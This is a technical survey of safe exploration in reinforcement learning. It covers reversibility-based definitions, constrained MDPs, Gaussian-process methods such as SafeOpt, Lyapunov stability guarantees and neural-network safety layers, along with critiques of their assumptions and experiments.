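# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: definitions, methods and guarantees

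## The problem and its first general definition, to 2012

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. Some errors do damage that no later action can repair. Safe exploration is the problem of gathering enough experience to act well without making any of those errors. The problem arises immediately on a physical machine, such as a helicopter, but hardly at all in a simulator, where a crash does no real damage.

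### Why learners assume that mistakes are reversible

The learning program, or agent, repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that grades the action. The environment then moves to a new state. This process is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Given the current state and action, earlier events do not affect the next state. The agent does not know these probabilities at the start. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that gives the highest expected sum of rewards. Often each reward in the sum is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay.

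A single irreversible loss can undermine this objective. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A detour takes 20 steps and carries no risk. The direct route has an expected reward of about 89 points per trip and the detour 80, so an agent that maximizes expected reward for one trip goes through the crowd. Over 23 or more trips, however, the detour has the higher expected total, and a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

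An agent that knew the 1% could work this out, but a learning agent has to find it out, and the standard way is to try actions. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) explain in *R-max* that, without prior knowledge, an agent cannot conclude that an action is good until it has tried the other actions in the same state and compared the results. Their algorithm, R-max, starts from a fictitious model in which every action in every state gives the largest possible reward. The agent follows the best plan for that model. Once it has recorded enough outcomes of an action, it replaces the optimistic entry with the observed frequencies and plans again. Because the model assigns high rewards to unfamiliar actions, the agent tends to try them, and in each stretch of acting it either gets close to the best achievable reward or has a good chance of learning something new. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that the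 agent reaches near-optimal average reward within a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Many later methods work in a similar way, by adding an exploration bonus, an extra reward for actions whose effects are still poorly known.

All of this depends on the agent being able to return to states, since it can compare the actions in a state only if it visits that state many times. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore thought their results interesting mainly where every state stays reachable from every other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call such an environment ergodic, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other, so the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. In the classification that *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) follows, this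 property is called "communicating", and "ergodic" has a stricter meaning: an ergodic MDP is one in which every fixed policy keeps the agent circulating through a single set of mutually reachable states. From here on, this report uses "ergodic" in the 2012 sense.

Ergodicity does not hold for helicopters, but the assumption is hard to drop, because without something in its place no learner can have a guarantee. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) show this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Trying either action could trap it in Hell, and ignoring either could mean missing Heaven. Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all of learning theory avoids this difficulty by assuming that any error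 is recoverable. Some authors reset the agent periodically, and some assume a communicating MDP. Others score the agent only against what was still achievable after its own mistakes, so an agent stuck in Hell can still score perfectly. Work on safety constraints still relies on a similar assumption, and *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) relaxes it only by allowing some states that the agent will eventually leave for good whatever it does.

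### Costs, labels and fallback policies

A designer who wants to keep an agent out of trouble could subtract a penalty from the reward for each harmful act. The size of the penalty is then a guess. If it is too small the agent learns to accept the harm, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing. A constrained MDP avoids the guess by keeping harm in a separate account. It has one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_k$ alongside the reward, each with a limit $d_i$, and a policy is acceptable only if

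$$J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total (or average) cost under policy π. The agent seeks the highest reward among the acceptable policies. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard formalism for safe exploration and released a set of test environments, Safety Gym, built around it. They also point out what the formalism leaves open. It defines which policies are acceptable and gives no method for staying within the limits while the agent is still learning what its actions cost. And because $J$ is an expectation, a policy can respect a limit above zero and still do serious harm on an unlucky run.

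An earlier approach sorted the states themselves into safe and unsafe ones. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, had industrial plants in mind, and defined a transition as fatal if its reward falls below a threshold τ. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens. It is critical if a safe way out exists but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. (Ray and colleagues describe the method as one in which people label the states; in the original, the reward threshold does the labelling.)

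Two components keep the agent out of the supercritical states. A safety function, learned from data, estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took a given action and then behaved cautiously. A fallback policy, such as a plant's existing controller, returns the system to known states when the agent reaches an unknown one. Hans and colleagues tested the method on a simplified gas turbine simulation with two state variables, fuel and "humming", a vibration in the combustion chamber that can wreck the machine. In many of its states, the current reward looks harmless although a fatal transition is already inevitable. They ran one experiment with a hand-written fallback policy and another with a policy learned from 324 demonstrated transitions. The agent observed no fatal transition in either, and one learning algorithm used the collected data to find a policy that performed as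 well as the optimal one. However, the simulation was small and deterministic, and the method came with no proof. Moldovan and Abbeel objected that it assesses safety using the best current estimate of the environment's behaviour and ignores how uncertain that estimate is.

### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel, both then at Berkeley, started from how people learn dangerous skills. A novice flying a radio-controlled helicopter first lifts it just off the ground and sets it down again, then for a long time keeps it low enough that it would land safely if the motor were switched off. Skiers avoid slopes that lead into a valley with no lift. The definition formalizes this practice of keeping a way back.

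The agent holds a belief β, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. It leaves a home state $s_0$ under an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At some time $T$ the operator recalls it, perhaps because fuel is low, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is δ-safe if

$$\exists\, \pi_r \text{ such that } \; E_\beta\, E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\, E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}] \,\big] \ge \delta .$$

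Here $S_T$ is the agent's state when it is recalled, $B_{s_0}$ equals 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it never does, and $P$ denotes the unknown transition probabilities, averaged under the belief. There must be a single return policy that brings the agent home with probability at least δ. (Most later work uses δ for the probability of failure that the user will tolerate.) In an ergodic environment, every policy meets this condition. The recall time is random, with a fixed chance of recall at each step, so δ bounds an average over possible recall times. A policy's return probability may therefore fall below δ at some recall times if it is high enough at others.

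Moldovan and Abbeel rejected three simpler definitions, each with a small counterexample.

Safety is a property of policies and cannot be defined by a list of safe states and actions, because it depends on how often the agent visits a state and on what it does next. In their example, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state. One can get home with probability 0.8 whenever the recall comes, and the other always ends in a trap, so no label on the shared state or action can be right for both.

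One test of safety is whether the agent has a way back in each possible world. Suppose the agent can step from its start to a state B, and there are two equally likely worlds. The way back runs through U in one and through L in the other. A return policy exists in both worlds, so the test is satisfied with certainty. But an agent at B does not know which world it is in and would have to guess which way to go.

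Replacing the belief with a single MDP that has the averaged transition probabilities, and testing for a return path there, gives the wrong result whenever the uncertainty is about a fact that stays fixed. Suppose the only way home is one step that is passable with probability 0.8, and a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home. But the step is actually either always passable or always blocked, so an agent that fails once will fail every time, and the probability of return is only 0.8.

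### A stricter rule that a computer can check

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that, under the correct definition, deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore also give one for a large family of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. The proof translates one of these problems, 3SAT, into a question about getting home. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives ("X or not-Y or Z"), and the task is to find truth values for the variables that satisfy every clause. In the translation, each clause becomes a stage on the way home with three states to choose from, one per alternative, and the agent can move on from a state only if its alternative is true. The agent's belief treats all assignments of truth values as equally likely. The agent steps out from home to the far end of the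 stages and waits there. It then has a nonzero chance of returning exactly when at least one assignment opens a path through every stage, and such an assignment satisfies the formula.

Their way round this is to go back to the averaged model, which is easy to solve, and to charge the agent for its uncertainty. Each action $a$ in state $s$ carries a penalty

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} E_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\; P_{s,a,s'} - E_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}]\big)\big],$$

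which is zero when the agent knows the outcome probabilities exactly and becomes more negative the more the possible worlds disagree. An exact correction exists, but it depends on the policy and on how each next state's value varies from world to world. The penalty σ assumes the worst about that variation: every next state is worth 1 in the worlds where it is less likely than average, and 0 where it is more likely. Since a probability of return always lies between 0 and 1, nothing worse is possible. The penalised value in the averaged model can therefore never exceed the true probability of return, and any policy that passes the penalised test is δ-safe.

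For the single uncertain step, the penalty is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32. Let $v$ be the bound on the probability of getting home. An attempt costs the penalty, reaches home (worth 1) with averaged probability 0.8, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, again worth $v$:

$$v = -0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2\,v, \qquad \text{so } v = 0.6 .$$

The true figure is 0.8, so the rule errs on the safe side, estimating the risk of getting stranded at 0.4 when it is really 0.2. Half of the penalty is unnecessary here, because home is worth 1 whether or not the step is passable. Replacing −0.32 with −0.16 in the equation gives exactly 0.8. Because of the shortcut, an agent required to keep a 0.7 chance of return from that spot would stay at home, although going is safe enough.

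The algorithm then has two steps. It first finds the best return policy by solving an ordinary MDP with averaged transitions, in which arriving home pays 1 and every uncertain action costs its penalty. This gives a value $v^*_s$ for each state, a lower bound on the chance of getting home from there. It next finds the outbound policy with the highest reward plus exploration bonus, subject to

$$E^{\gamma p}_{s_0,\pi_o} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big( (1-\gamma)\, v^*_{S_t} + \gamma\, \sigma_{S_t,A_t} \big) \ge \delta ,$$

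where $p$ denotes the averaged transition probabilities. This is a constrained MDP, and linear programming solves both steps. The agent takes one action, updates its belief with what it sees, and plans again. Any exploration method that works through a bonus, R-max included, fits into the second step unchanged.

The belief has to allow the agent to learn about places before it goes there, for instance by seeing the height of the next square. Otherwise no unknown action could become safe enough to try. In the published listing, the agent's current state becomes the new home state each time it replans, so the bound applies to each plan separately and not to the whole run. If each of fifty plans actually carried an independent 2% risk of stranding the agent, it would have about a 36% chance of completing them all without being stranded.

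### The Mars experiment

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on small grids whose squares had heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. An R-max explorer jumped into pits and got stuck. The constrained explorer avoided a doubtful descent until it had seen more of the map and found that a way back existed.

The larger test simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km area of Martian terrain, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It started with a rough height map from satellite data and measured nearby ground more precisely as it drove. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The rover was scored on how much it reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of uncertainty about the terrain.

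| Required probability of return | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon drove into a crater it could not climb out of and spent the remaining steps there. Its exploration bonus is guaranteed to produce efficient learning only in ergodic environments, and this one was not ergodic. A rover that preserves its way back can still reach the rest of the map. Among the constrained runs, those with a looser δ learned more because more of the terrain was open to the rover, while requiring that return be certain prevented any exploration. A constraint of 0.98 on the plain averaged model, without the penalty σ, did as badly as no constraint, which shows that the third counterexample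 matters in practice.

The evidence is also thin because the comparison covers only one patch of ground, with one entropy figure per setting. It measures how much the rover learned but not how often it became unable to return home. Planning time is a more practical limit. Waiting six seconds before each move is feasible for a rover but not for a helicopter, the example that motivated the work. The grid had only 5,000 squares, and *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) criticises the method for solving a large linear program at every step, which is demanding even for small state spaces.

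### Is reversibility the right test?

Ray and colleagues object to the definition. They grant that reversibility can be a good rule of thumb in some robotics problems, but consider it irrelevant in many others, since "it rules out irreversible good actions as well as bad." *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that must always be able to restore its starting state. Such an agent can never make an omelette, however large the reward, because it would have to break eggs.

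They found two further faults. A test of whether the starting state is still reachable does not measure the size of the damage, so one broken vase counts the same as a hundred. It also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from doing anything irreversible. In one of their simulated environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for losing the starting state takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a graded penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. It measures how many states have become harder to reach than if the agent had done nothing.

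The strength of the objection depends on what a "state" includes. In the Mars model, each state is a square of ground and "home" is one of those squares, so the rule matches what the rover's operators would want. But the same rule forbids cooking the eggs if the state includes them, and it permits the robot to run over a bystander whom the state leaves out, provided the robot can still drive home. Reversibility therefore protects the agent's own freedom of movement well, but it protects other things only as far as the modeller has included them in the state, and then too rigidly.

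Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows other safety conditions besides the ability to return. A user can require the agent to be able to return within a set number of steps, set a minimum expected reward, or cap the probability of leaving a set of states and actions declared safe. Several of these conditions can be combined, each at its own level. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel gave example uses for the main criteria. Requiring a way back suits a robot crawling through earthquake rubble, where the danger is getting stuck. A minimum reward suits a chemical plant that experiments with its settings but must keep covering its costs. A declared safe set suits a helicopter, because experienced pilots can specify the ranges of position, speed and tilt from which it would still land safely if the controls were shut off.

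## Expanding a region known to be safe, from 2015

Moldovan and Abbeel's method required a probability for every form the terrain might take before it could assess whether a step was safe. A simpler approach is to start from a few options that people already trust and try only those similar enough that they must also be safe. Each trial gives evidence about similar options, so the set known to be safe grows. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. One of their motivating problems was rehabilitation after spinal cord injury, where physicians choose among many patterns of electrical stimulation and a bad pattern can cause pain.

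SafeOpt chooses from a finite set of decisions. Each decision $x$ has an unknown value $f(x)$, and trying it returns a noisy measurement of $f(x)$. A decision is safe if $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. Unlike an action in an MDP, a decision does not change which options are available next, so the learner cannot get stuck. Sui and colleagues accepted this narrower setting in return for a simpler algorithm and stronger guarantees.

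### Gaussian processes and Lipschitz constants

To judge a decision before trying it, SafeOpt needs a prediction and a limit on the prediction's error. A Gaussian process provides both. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The user chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. After $t$ measurements $y_t$ with noise variance $\eta^2$, the model's mean and variance at any point are

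$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \eta^2 I)^{-1} y_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \eta^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x),$$

where $k_t(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the measured points, and $K_t$ those among the measured points. Suppose that the variance before any data is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the only measurement so far is 2. At a point whose correlation with the measured one is 0.9, the model predicts 1.78 with a standard deviation of 0.45. Where the correlation is 0.1, it predicts 0.20 with a standard deviation of almost 1, so the measurement has told it very little.

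A confidence interval extends β standard deviations either side of the mean. For a safety proof, the intervals must contain the true function $f$ at all points and in all rounds simultaneously, which requires an assumption about $f$. The kernel defines a family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and assigns each a norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more strongly or rapidly. If the user knows an upper limit on the norm of $f$, a formula gives a sufficiently large β.

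The other assumption is a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast $f$ can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\, d(x,x'),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two decisions.

### How SafeOpt works

The user supplies the kernel, $L$, $h$ and a seed set of decisions known to be safe. Each round then has four steps.

1. SafeOpt computes the confidence interval of every decision and intersects it with the earlier ones. The lower bound $\ell(x)$ can therefore only rise, and the upper bound $u(x)$ can only fall.
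2. It certifies a decision $x'$ as safe if some $x$ in the current safe set satisfies $\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$.
3. Within the safe set it picks out expanders and possible maximisers. An expander is a decision that would allow at least one new certification if its value turned out to be as high as $u(x)$. A possible maximiser is one whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
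4. It tries whichever of these candidates has the widest confidence interval.

If $h = 1$, $L = 2$ and a decision has a lower bound of 1.8, its value is at least 0.8 above $h$ and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every decision within 0.4 is safe. With an upper bound of 2.2, a measurement could extend this radius to as much as 0.6, and the decision is an expander if anything uncertified lies within that distance. The algorithm would still run if the user wrongly set $L$ to 1, but the proof would no longer hold. The certified radius would double to 0.8, and at that distance the true value could be as low as 0.2.

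Theorem 1 of the paper gives the guarantee. It assumes that $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, that the squared norm of $f$ is at most $B$, that the noise is bounded, and that every seed is safe. The multiplier β must satisfy

$$\beta_t^2 = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the most that $t$ measurements could reveal about the function. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe decision, and after a finite number of rounds it identifies a decision whose value is within ε of the reachable optimum. The number of rounds grows with the size of the reachable set and with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

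The reachable optimum is the best decision that repeated certification could reach from the seed set if $f$ were known to within ε. It may be much worse than the global optimum. If decisions lie along a line and an unsafe stretch separates the seed from a higher peak, no chain of certificates can cross that stretch, because a certified radius never contains an unsafe point. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm that knows $f$ only to within ε could certify a decision outside the set reachable this way, so no safe method of this kind can guarantee finding the global optimum.

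### Films and recorded stimulation data

Sui and colleagues first drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process, so that the model's assumptions held exactly, and started from 100 random safe seeds on each. They compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, an established method that picks the highest upper confidence bound and has no safety rule, and with Safe-UCB, which applies the same selection rule within the certified set. GP-UCB found values above the reachable optimum but made many unsafe picks. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because its rule gave no weight to testing low-value decisions at the edge of the safe set, even where they would have expanded it. SafeOpt avoided this and on average came closer to the reachable optimum.

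The next test used MovieLens, a data set of film ratings by 943 people. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the person had rated the film below the overall average. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth suggestion was a film the user disliked. The medical test used 351 recorded stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, and the goal was to maximize muscle activity. The algorithm chose among past recordings, so no animal was at risk.

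SafeOpt made unsafe picks in these tests, though rarely. The theorem allows failure with probability δ, so these picks do not contradict it. Moreover, the kernel for the film and rat data was itself estimated from data, and nobody could check that the true function met the theorem's conditions.

### Carrying the rule to MDPs

A rover cannot jump directly to any square it has certified as safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause therefore added two conditions in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. A new state must be reachable in one step from the previous safe set, and there must be a way back to that set through certified states. The return condition keeps the idea behind δ-safe policies, but here the transitions are known and deterministic and only the safety of each state is unknown, so a shortest-path search replaces the large linear program.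 They proved that the method explores the whole safely reachable region with high probability. In a simulation on Martian terrain, it covered over 80% of that region. A version without the return condition soon got stuck, and a version with the return condition but no safety threshold tried to enter a crater. For this test, however, they replaced the β from the proof with a constant chosen to give safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run.

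### Stability as the meaning of safety

Known transitions are a strong requirement when a machine still has to learn how it responds to commands. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) removed this requirement in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. Their system has continuous states, and taking action $a$ in state $x$ leads to state $f(x,a)$, where $f$ is the sum of a rough engineering model and an unknown error that they learn with a Gaussian process. Safety means staying inside the region of attraction, the states from which the current policy always brings the system back to its target.

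Control engineers find such regions with a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, its energy is often a good choice. Suppose that under policy π

$$v(f(x,\pi(x))) < v(x)$$

for every state other than the target with $v(x) \le c$. Then a system that starts in this set stays in it and eventually settles at the target. A question about the whole future thus becomes a check on a single step.

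Two obstacles stand in the way of that check. Since $f$ is uncertain, Berkenkamp and colleagues replace the left-hand side with $u_n(x,\pi(x))$, the upper end of a confidence interval after $n$ measurements. And since there are infinitely many states, they lay a grid over them so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, and require a margin at each grid point:

$$u_n(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_\Delta\, \tau .$$

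The constant $L_\Delta$ limits how much the one-step change in $v$ can differ between neighbouring states. It combines the Lipschitz constants of the system, the policy and $v$. With $L_\Delta = 5$ and τ = 0.01, for example, $v$ must fall by more than 0.05 at every grid point to guarantee that it falls everywhere in between.

Learning starts from a policy that is stable in some small region. The algorithm looks for the policy and the largest $c$ that pass the grid check. It then explores the region where $v$ is below $c$ by trying the state and action with the most uncertain outcome, choosing only from those certain to keep the system in the region. An exploratory action may raise $v$, as long as $v$ stays below $c$, because the current policy can bring the system back from there. The new measurement narrows the confidence intervals, so more grid points pass the check and the region can expand.

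Theorem 4 covers an idealized version of this procedure. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no exploratory action leaves it. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm has explored at least as much as one that starts from the same safe set and is given the effects of actions there to within ε. The theorem assumes that the system can reach any state in the region and that the best policy can be computed at each stage. Finding that policy is intractable in general, so the practical algorithm uses gradient descent and lacks the guarantee of full exploration.

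The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The engineering model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the region of attraction of a small neural network policy was much larger than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell.

The theorem's guarantee did not fully cover this run, because Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical intervals too wide for efficient learning and fixed β at 2. As they acknowledge, this gives high confidence that the decrease condition holds at each state separately, but a region of attraction requires it to hold at all its states together. The grid is a harder limit to overcome, because its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, a pendulum, described by its angle and angular velocity, needs 10,000 checks, and a machine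 with six state variables would need a trillion.

### Can anyone know the bounds?

SafeOpt and its descendants became popular for tuning robot controllers, including a quadrotor's. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined whether the guarantees apply to the algorithms people run. (Bayesian optimization searches for the best input of an unknown function in few trials, using a statistical model to choose each trial.) As far as they could find, every implementation had replaced the theoretical β with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. This is because the theoretical value is too large to be useful. Even with $\gamma_t = 1$ and δ = 0.01, the formula in Theorem 1 gives a β of about 314 in the tenth round, and intervals that wide would certify almost nothing as safe.

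Newer formulas give much smaller values, and Fiedler and colleagues built one into SafeOpt. These formulas still require an upper limit on the RKHS norm. Mathematicians can express this norm in many ways, but Fiedler and colleagues knew of none that would let an engineer calculate a limit from knowledge of a real machine. Engineers also cannot test a value first, because SafeOpt was designed for situations where even the trial runs must be safe.

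They measured the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a true norm of 10, running each algorithm 10,000 times on each function. Final performance is the value found, as a share of the distance from the safety threshold to the true maximum.

| Algorithm | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a safety violation, average | Runs with a safety violation, worst function | Final performance |
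|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

The usual shortcut did little harm on most functions, which fits the good results robotics groups have reported with it. On the worst function, however, it led to a violation in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, and users cannot tell in advance which kind of function they will face on a given machine. Choosing a very high norm limit does not solve the problem, because when the limit was twice the true norm, two thirds of the runs never left the seed set.

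Their alternative, LoSBO (last row), uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe option to try next. To certify an option, it takes the latest measurement $y$ at $x$, subtracts the largest possible noise $E$, and applies the Lipschitz rule: $x'$ is safe if $y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$. With $h = 1$ and $L = 2$, a measurement of 2.0 and noise of at most 0.2 again give a radius of 0.4. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, no violation can occur, and the user can adjust β freely. However, there is no proof that LoSBO explores everything it safely could.

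It also still needs the Lipschitz constant $L$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers can obtain this constant from physical knowledge or accurate simulations. They also write that nobody can yet guarantee that SafeOpt and its variants will be safe on a real machine as long as safety rests on a norm limit. Their experiments do not test whether engineers can obtain $L$ in practice, because they computed it from the true function, which no real user knows, and added 10%.

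Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, agree that guessing the norm is unrealistic, but they consider a Lipschitz constant $L$ about as hard to estimate. Their example is a system whose state is multiplied by a constant $a$ at each step. The state settles when $a = 0.9999$ but grows without bound when $a = 1.0001$, so a tiny change in the parameter causes a huge change in performance at the edge of the safe region, where a reliable $L$ matters most.

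Tokmak and colleagues propose estimating the norm from data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, and uses a value near the top of the range of their norms as the estimate. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two. The method then tuned the controller of a real rotary pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. But the safety proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this imposes a prior belief about the function, so the method still depends on an assumption that can't be verified. The guarantee is also fairly loose. With the settings used in their experiments, the guaranteed probability of a run without violations is a little over 89%.

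Later work has continued this approach. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also criticizes most algorithms for fixing β, and uses the RKHS norm in place of a Lipschitz constant. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the known norm with a model that can generate sample functions, and proves safety for each iteration. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (September 2026) still lists both problems as open: safety depends heavily on the Gaussian process settings, which are hard to determine for a truly unknown function, and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is not trivial to find.

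### Faster exploration with the same prerequisites

Gaussian processes are also slow, because the time an update takes grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (September 2026), Murali, Deka and Baumann avoid this slowdown for MDPs with finitely many states. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, predicts the safety of a state from a weighted average of measurements within a fixed distance λ. It keeps running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only a few of them, so an update takes the same time however much data there is. The algorithm uses the certification rule and return condition of the 2016 method. It explores until the uncertainty in the safe set is low enough, then pursues reward inside that set.

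Murali and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and the proof needs no norm limit. Their guarantee about reward is weaker because states up to λ apart can differ by as much as $L\lambda$, and more data cannot remove that part of the error. With the values in their experiments ($L$ = 0.08, λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99), the policy may fall short of the best safe one by a little over 16, where the maximum is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

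On a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP explored with 0.79 seconds of computing and no violations, while an older method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. That comparison is doubtful, because 1,979 is more than the grid's 1,600 squares and the older method ran with a rule that stops expanding the safe set early. CoLSAFE-MDP also needs more steps, because it expands the safe set more cautiously. It therefore suits a rover with a slow processor better than a task where steps must be kept to a minimum.

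The user must still supply a safe seed set, the exact transitions and a correct $L$. Murali and colleagues suggest that a Lipschitz constant is more intuitive to estimate from data than a norm. Fiedler and colleagues had already rejected estimating the constant from data when no violation is acceptable, because collecting the data means trying options whose safety depends on that constant.

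## Correcting and constraining neural network policies, from 2018

A robot with dozens of sensors has far too many states for a grid, and Gaussian processes slow down as data accumulate. Policies for such robots are usually neural networks, which turn sensor readings into motor commands. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward, but before training its commands are more or less arbitrary. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) proposed letting the network output any action and correcting it just before the machine carries it out. They had robots and data centre cooling in mind, and aimed for no constraint violations at any point during learning.

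### The safety layer

The method needs a safety signal, a measurable quantity such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit $C$. Dalal and colleagues assume that over one time step the signal changes roughly in proportion to the action:

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a .$$

Here $\bar c(s)$ is the current signal, $s'$ is the next state, and $a$ is the action, written as a list of numbers. The list $g(s)$ contains the sensitivities, the amounts by which the signal rises per unit of each number in $a$. A second, small neural network, trained on recorded transitions, computes $g(s)$ from the state. In the experiments, 10 hidden neurons were enough.

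When the policy proposes an action $\mu(s)$, the safety layer finds the closest action whose predicted signal is within the limit. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the answer takes only a few lines of arithmetic:

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{g(s)^\top \mu(s) + \bar c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right), \qquad a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda\, g(s).$$

If the proposed action is acceptable, the multiplier λ is zero and the action is left unchanged. Suppose the signal is 0.85, the limit $C$ is 0.9, the action is a single number with sensitivity 0.1, and the policy proposes 1. The predicted signal is 0.95, which exceeds the limit. The multiplier is (0.1 + 0.85 − 0.9)/0.01 = 5, so the corrected action is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which brings the predicted signal down to 0.9. If the true sensitivity were 0.15, the corrected action would still raise the signal to 0.925, so it is wise to set $C$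 somewhat below the level at which harm begins.

Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball, in one dimension or three, to follow a target that kept jumping to new places. The ball had to stay between 0 and 1 on each axis, and the layer began correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. In the other two, the agent fired thrusters to bring a spaceship to a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. They trained the agent 10 times on each task and ran a test episode after every training episode. With the safety layer, no test episode ended in a violation. They also tried penalizing the agent for approaching a boundary instead of using the layer, with six different widths of penalty zone. Many episodes ended in violations at every width, and the best width differed from task to task with no clear pattern.

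The layer also made learning faster. A violation ended the episode, so an agent that kept hitting walls rarely reached the target and had little to learn from. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target.

### What the layer takes for granted

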